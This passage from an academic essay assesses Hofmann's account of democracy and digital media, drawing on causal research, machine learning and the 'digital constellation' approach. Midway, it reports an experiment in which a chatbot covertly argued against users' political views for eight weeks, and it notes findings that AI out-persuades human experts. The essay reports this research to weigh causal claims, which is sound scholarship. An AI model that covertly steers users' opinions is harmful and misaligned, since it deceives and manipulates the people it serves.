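Even on a platform that nobody dominates, people can speak without anyone in power having to respond. Berg and Hofmann themselves warn that the current emphasis on public discourse and social movements may lead people to neglect organisational ties to parliaments and parties, which make the decisions. In her expert report, Hofmann relays the criticism that digital movements lack the structures parties use to reach binding decisions and reconcile competing demands. She had already written in 2019 that people were coming to equate democracy with making themselves heard, at the expense of thinking together.

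Hofmann therefore largely makes this objection herself, and the harder question is how to create the missing ties. Deseriis gives some examples in *Rethinking the Digital Democratic Affordance and Its Impact on Political Representation*. Estonia's parliament must process any citizens' proposal with at least 1,000 certified digital signatures, and Finland's must discuss any initiative with 50,000. Both parliaments can reject the proposals.

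Software makes it easy to collect the signatures, but the duty to respond comes from a law. Votes on the Rousseau platform were directly connected to a governing party, yet the party's leaders controlled the agenda. People who speak up online need some say over what comes to a vote and an institution that must act on the result. They cannot get either just by practising new forms of participation.

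### Which changes are gains

Berg and Hofmann decline to say whether digital democracy strengthens or weakens democracy overall. They call many of the changes ambivalent and note that democratic principles often conflict. This is reasonable, but they also write that not all experiments are emancipatory and that some are manipulative or anti-democratic. Such judgements require a standard, and the normative sense of digital democracy does not supply one, because the idea that people can alter democracy holds whether a government restricts the vote or extends it.

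Deseriis proposes a possible standard for judging whether digital tools democratise representation or only modernise it. They democratise it if they move power towards people who ordinarily lack it and so increase political equality. A tool that makes officials easier to reach, for example, may modernise representation without changing who has power. To judge a tool, he looks at its design, the rules for its use, and how many people take part and how well. The Rousseau platform does poorly by this standard. Its votes could bind the party, but leaders kept control of the agenda, and turnout tended to fall as the number of votes rose.

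Hofmann comes close to the same standard in her expert report for Embacher and colleagues. She finds that digital campaigns on issues such as climate protection draw mostly on students and on pupils at academic secondary schools. Young people with the lowest school-leaving certificate hardly appear among the politically active. She concludes that digital participation brings in some new groups but further disadvantages people whose concerns already get too little attention. By this standard, more petitions could be a loss for democracy if the new petitioners were people politicians already listened to.

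Someone who cared most about free expression could count the same petitions as a gain. If Hofmann made equality her general standard, she would be taking sides on what democracy means, a question she prefers to leave open. But she and Berg could say which principle they are applying each time they call a change emancipatory or anti-democratic, so that readers who rank the principles differently could judge for themselves.

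## Causal evidence, machine learning and uptake

Hofmann objects to causal accounts of media and democracy, but it is unclear from her texts what she is denying. She could mean that the two are not causally related at all, that technology is a cause but not the only or main one, or that technology affects politics without determining the result. All three claims appear in her work, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

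### Three claims about causes

The boldest claim is that there is no causal relation, and it comes mainly from the 2019 article, where Hofmann proposes a constellation "rather than a causal relationship". She advises readers to resist thinking in causal terms about how a centrally managed network would have changed the public sphere, and she concludes that today's changes in democracy come from co-evolution rather than causation. Berg and Hofmann are more careful, writing that the links between the public sphere, democratic practices and digital technology "cannot be easily understood" in causal terms.

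Elsewhere Hofmann objects only to the idea of a single cause. She admires Anderson's history because it has no "single driver", and Berg and Hofmann reject "monocausal" explanations in both their introduction and conclusion. In other passages she objects to determinism. A constellation makes political action possible "without determining" it, and digital technologies may lend themselves to certain uses in a democracy but do not require them.

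Only the claim that there is no causal relation conflicts with ordinary research on media effects. Smoking causes lung cancer, although other things cause it too and most smokers never get it. Similarly, a researcher can find that a platform lowers trust in parliament without believing that it is the only cause or that it must have this effect everywhere.

Hofmann's own wording also implies causes. She writes that society shapes communication technologies as much as they shape society, and she calls changing democratic practices "one driver" of the evolution of social networks. If two things shape each other, each has a causal effect on the other. In her second footnote, she concedes that the effects of constellations "may imply causal mechanisms" but explains that she is more interested in social, political and media changes that occur together. This statement about her interests is much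 easier to defend than the claim in the main text.

The same footnote cites the political scientist Bruce Bimber, who calls digital media a changed "context for action, not a variable". He means that communication and information have become cheaper, so people have more opportunities to act. But fast internet connections reached some districts years before others, and researchers who compare those districts are treating Bimber's context as a variable.

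A better defence of the bold claim is that the circulation of news is part of what a national public is, as players are part of a team. Newspapers therefore don't create a public that could then exist without them. Nobody can compare a large democracy that has media with one that has none. This defence works for media in general but not for a particular ranking system, because a company can change the ranking for half its users and leave it unchanged for the other half.

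### What began before social media

Hofmann also uses timing to argue about causes. She lists changes in representative democracy that began before the internet became a mass medium. Old conflicts such as that between capital and labour lost importance, and class-based loyalty to parties declined with them. The share of swing voters grew, parties moved to the centre and became harder to tell apart, and turnout began to fall across Europe. Power moved from parliaments towards governments, private companies and international organisations. She infers that social networks "did not cause the decay" of the conventional channels of participation.

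So social media did not start the decline, but they may have sped it up. Suppose a party lost 1 percent of its members a year in the 1990s and 3 percent a year once most of its supporters had joined social networks. The decline would be older than the networks, yet the networks might account for most of the later losses. If a corruption scandal broke in the same years, the networks might account for none of those losses. Researchers cannot tell which is true from the dates alone. They have to compare similar people or places that differed in their use of the networks.

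Hofmann's proposal that citizens who had tired of parties helped to shape social media needs the same kind of support. The disaffection did come first, as her account requires, but so did many other developments, so the order of events is weak evidence. Cases in which a company built or changed a feature because of how people were using its service politically would be stronger evidence. She fairly complains that few scholars have studied media as an effect of democratic change, but her own case also lacks this research.

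### What causal studies have found

Researchers have studied the opposite direction, from media to politics, extensively. Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, collected 496 articles in a search that ended in September 2021. They counted 354 associations between digital media use and the ten most studied political outcomes.

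Most of this evidence is correlational. It may show, for example, that heavy users of social media trust their government less, but not whether social media lowered their trust or distrustful people use social media more. Only 24 articles used methods that can support a causal conclusion. Some researchers ran field experiments on the platforms. Others looked for an outside factor that changed some people's internet access and could affect their politics only through that access, then compared people whose access changed with people whose access did not.

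The results of the causal studies mostly matched those of the correlational ones. Digital media increased political participation and knowledge, but they also increased polarisation and support for populists, and reduced trust. These results make it hard to argue that media and democracy have no causal relation.

The results help Hofmann more on the question of speed, at least for voting. Causal studies of participation in established democracies mostly looked at voting and turnout, and largely found mobilising effects. So digital media do not seem to have hastened the fall in turnout, and may have slowed it. But most of the causal studies on trust found that digital media reduced it, although one found that broadband had no effect on people's trust in each other. Social media may therefore have sped up a loss of institutional trust that began before them.

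Effects also varied widely by setting. In Russia, social media increased xenophobic violence only in areas where nationalist feeling already existed. The effect was especially strong for crimes with many perpetrators, which suggests that people used the networks to organise attacks. In Europe, consuming right-leaning digital media increased votes for the far right, especially in the south, while public broadcasting and high journalistic standards seem to have softened the effect in the north. In Malaysia, internet access reduced support for an authoritarian populist government.

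The Russian result bears on all three claims. Social media had an effect, so there was a causal relation. But they had this effect only in combination with local nationalism, so they were not the sole cause, and the same technology did not have the same result elsewhere. Hofmann could use this study as an example of a constellation, although finding it required a causal method.

Small differences in design also matter. In one field experiment, people who saw opposing political views on Twitter became more polarised. In another, two-month experiment, people who received news on Facebook from outlets on the other side came to dislike their opponents less. An American experiment changed people's browser defaults to partisan news sites. Their opinions did not shift substantially, but they lost trust in mainstream media over the long term. "Exposure to the other side" is evidently too broad to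 describe a cause, as is the even broader term "social media".

Twenty-four articles are weak evidence for conclusions about the whole world, and research on the United States is heavily overrepresented in the review as a whole. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found no causal study of participation in the authoritarian states of Africa or the Middle East. Researchers had registered their plans in advance for only 13 of the 354 measurements, and the small number of null results may mean that some studies without a clear finding were not published.

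The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up* reports that a new team from Tongji University, Cambridge and Duke repeated the review with studies up to March 2024 and confirmed its main findings. The announcement's subtitle is "Digital media threatens democracy", but Lisa Oswald, who co-led the original review, is more guarded in the text. She describes the mounting evidence as correlational and says that researchers urgently need to find out "What causes what?"

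Hofmann's complaint about one-sided research still holds. Every article that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues used for their ten outcomes treated digital media use as the independent variable, the supposed cause, so their review could not have shown that political change shapes media. Experiments on individuals also miss changes that affect everyone at once. If a party rewrites its rules because nearly all voters are now online, the change affects the treatment and control groups alike.

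An experiment with chatbots shows how much can depend on the way people use a technology. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

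Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The large effect is further evidence against the claim that technology and politics have no causal relation. The difference between the two effects supports the claim that technology does not determine the outcome, since the size of the effect depended on whether people had an open conversation about politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out that a chatbot cannot force anyone to have one, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

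The study covers one policy and one route of influence, so it cannot show what happens when millions of people ask chatbots for their news, or when a party changes its campaign in response.

### Machine learning and the premise of immaturity

Hofmann had turned to this technology before chatbots became common. In *Machine Learning, Political Participation and the Transformations of Democratic Self-Determination*, Hofmann and Iglesias Keller (2024) mostly avoid the term "artificial intelligence" because experts cannot agree on what it covers. They write instead about machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data and applies them to new cases. Many scholars of democracy fear it could violate fundamental rights or replace democratic decisions. Hofmann and Iglesias Keller take these concerns seriously but think that such scholars underestimate how malleable the technology is. They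 argue that democracies constantly renegotiate rights and institutions, and that they can negotiate the place of machine learning too, especially because the technology is far from mature.

They illustrate this with three lines of criticism, beginning with algorithmic bias. A program that learns from a firm's past hiring decisions may favour the same kind of people the firm did. But its developers had to choose what it should predict, which data to train it on and how to adjust it, and other people can challenge those choices. Human judgement is not a neutral standard for comparison either. The chapter cites research showing that liberal justices on the US Supreme Court supported free-speech claims more than conservative ones did. In another study, justices on Brazil's Supreme Court were more likely to disagree with a ruling when the reporting justice was a woman.

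As more institutions began to use automated decision-making, organised opposition emerged from established digital-rights groups and from new organisations such as AlgorithmWatch in Germany and the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain. The remaining criticism concerns knowledge. For instance, a government that learns about citizens from patterns in their data may see less need to ask them what they want. Hofmann and Iglesias Keller think critical research can itself influence the technology, because scholars who describe such problems help define the technology and set standards for its legitimate use.

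Someone who sees machine learning as a threat could reply that negotiation is slow, and that someone denied a benefit by a faulty program needs the money now. The parties to the negotiation are also unequal. The chapter cites AlgorithmWatch's 2021 account of ending a research project on Instagram after threats from Facebook, the company it was studying. Facebook was able to stop its critics from collecting the facts they needed.

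The premise that AI systems are immature no longer holds if "immature" means not yet good at politically important tasks. The chapter's most recent sources date from spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI systems are now more persuasive than human experts in written conversations.

It may still hold in another sense, since both the systems and the rules for them keep changing. The European Commission designed its 2021 proposal for the AI Act around particular uses of AI. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models before they adopted the law in 2024. This illustrates the renegotiation that Hofmann and Iglesias Keller describe. It also shows that rapid change can make negotiation harder, because lawmakers had to revise their text for systems that hardly anyone had used when the drafting began.

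The argument would be stronger without the premise. Hofmann already claimed in 2019 that people still fight over the form of established networks, so a technology does not have to be young to be negotiable. How many people and offices have come to depend on a system, and who can change it, matter more. A weak system built into every welfare office's procedures may be harder to change than a powerful one that nobody relies on yet.

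People who negotiate over a technology also need to know what it does. *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* considers specific effects of today's AI on self-rule, equality, elections and the competition between democracies and autocracies. It argues that studying these effects will help researchers more than speculating about future general intelligence. This approach is compatible with the view that the technology is malleable. Legislators who want to regulate political chatbots would benefit from knowing that an open argument persuaded people far more than eight weeks of covert ones.

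### The digital constellation and other uses of the work

Hofmann has addressed policymakers as well as scholars. She co-wrote the 2020 report on young people's civic engagement and, with many others, a 2021 statement by the German academies of science on digitalisation and democracy. She also spoke on the topic to the Baltic Sea Parliamentary Conference, according to its record of the meeting. These roles show that she is sought after as an adviser, but not that governments have adopted the idea of mediated democracy.

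In 2021, the Brasília journal RDP reprinted Hofmann's 2019 article in English, in an issue with a special section on democracy, fake news and elections. The article warns against blaming media for political change, but it appeared among contributions on a problem that people very often blame on media.

The approach closest to mediated democracy is the digital constellation, which Berg developed with Niklas Rakowski and Thorsten Thiel in 2020. Like Hofmann, Berg et al. refuse to separate technology from society and then look for the effects of one on the other. They cite Hofmann's article only once, alongside another work, for the general point that the conditions of democratic politics have changed. They take the word "constellation" from Theodor Adorno and Jürgen Habermas, whereas Hofmann traces it to Weber.

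Berg et al. direct their main criticism at sociology. They examine five German-language books on digital society and find that all five treat politics as a by-product of technical, economic or cultural change. One is by Reckwitz, and Hofmann borrowed the idea of a training ground from his earlier work. Berg et al. insist that people acting together can shape their society to some extent, and they argue that political science has no subject without that assumption.

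They also divide the analysis into three levels, which Hofmann does not. The lowest level consists of the properties of digital data, which people can store, send through networks and process automatically. The middle level consists of the now-common practices that these properties make possible, such as many-to-many communication. The top level consists of fairly stable social arrangements, such as today's platform economy. They treat the properties as constant. Hofmann is more sceptical, since she follows Luhmann in holding that nobody can observe the whole medium and finds attempts to pin down its basic properties unsatisfying.

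The division makes it easier to identify the source of a political difference. Computers can store and process data about voters, so parties can profile them and send each group its own message. But this micro-targeting has developed differently in the United States and Germany, which differ in law, political culture and the behaviour of party elites. A researcher can hold the technology's properties constant and ask which of these conditions caused the difference.

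This is close to a causal question, and Berg et al. go on to make what looks like a causal claim. They write that interactive digital media now reinforce a populist style of politics, and that platforms that depend on advertising help sustain it. The causal studies in the 2022 review give some support to the claim about populism, since most of them found that digital media increased it. To test the separate claim about advertising, researchers would have to compare platforms that depend on advertising with similar ones that do not.
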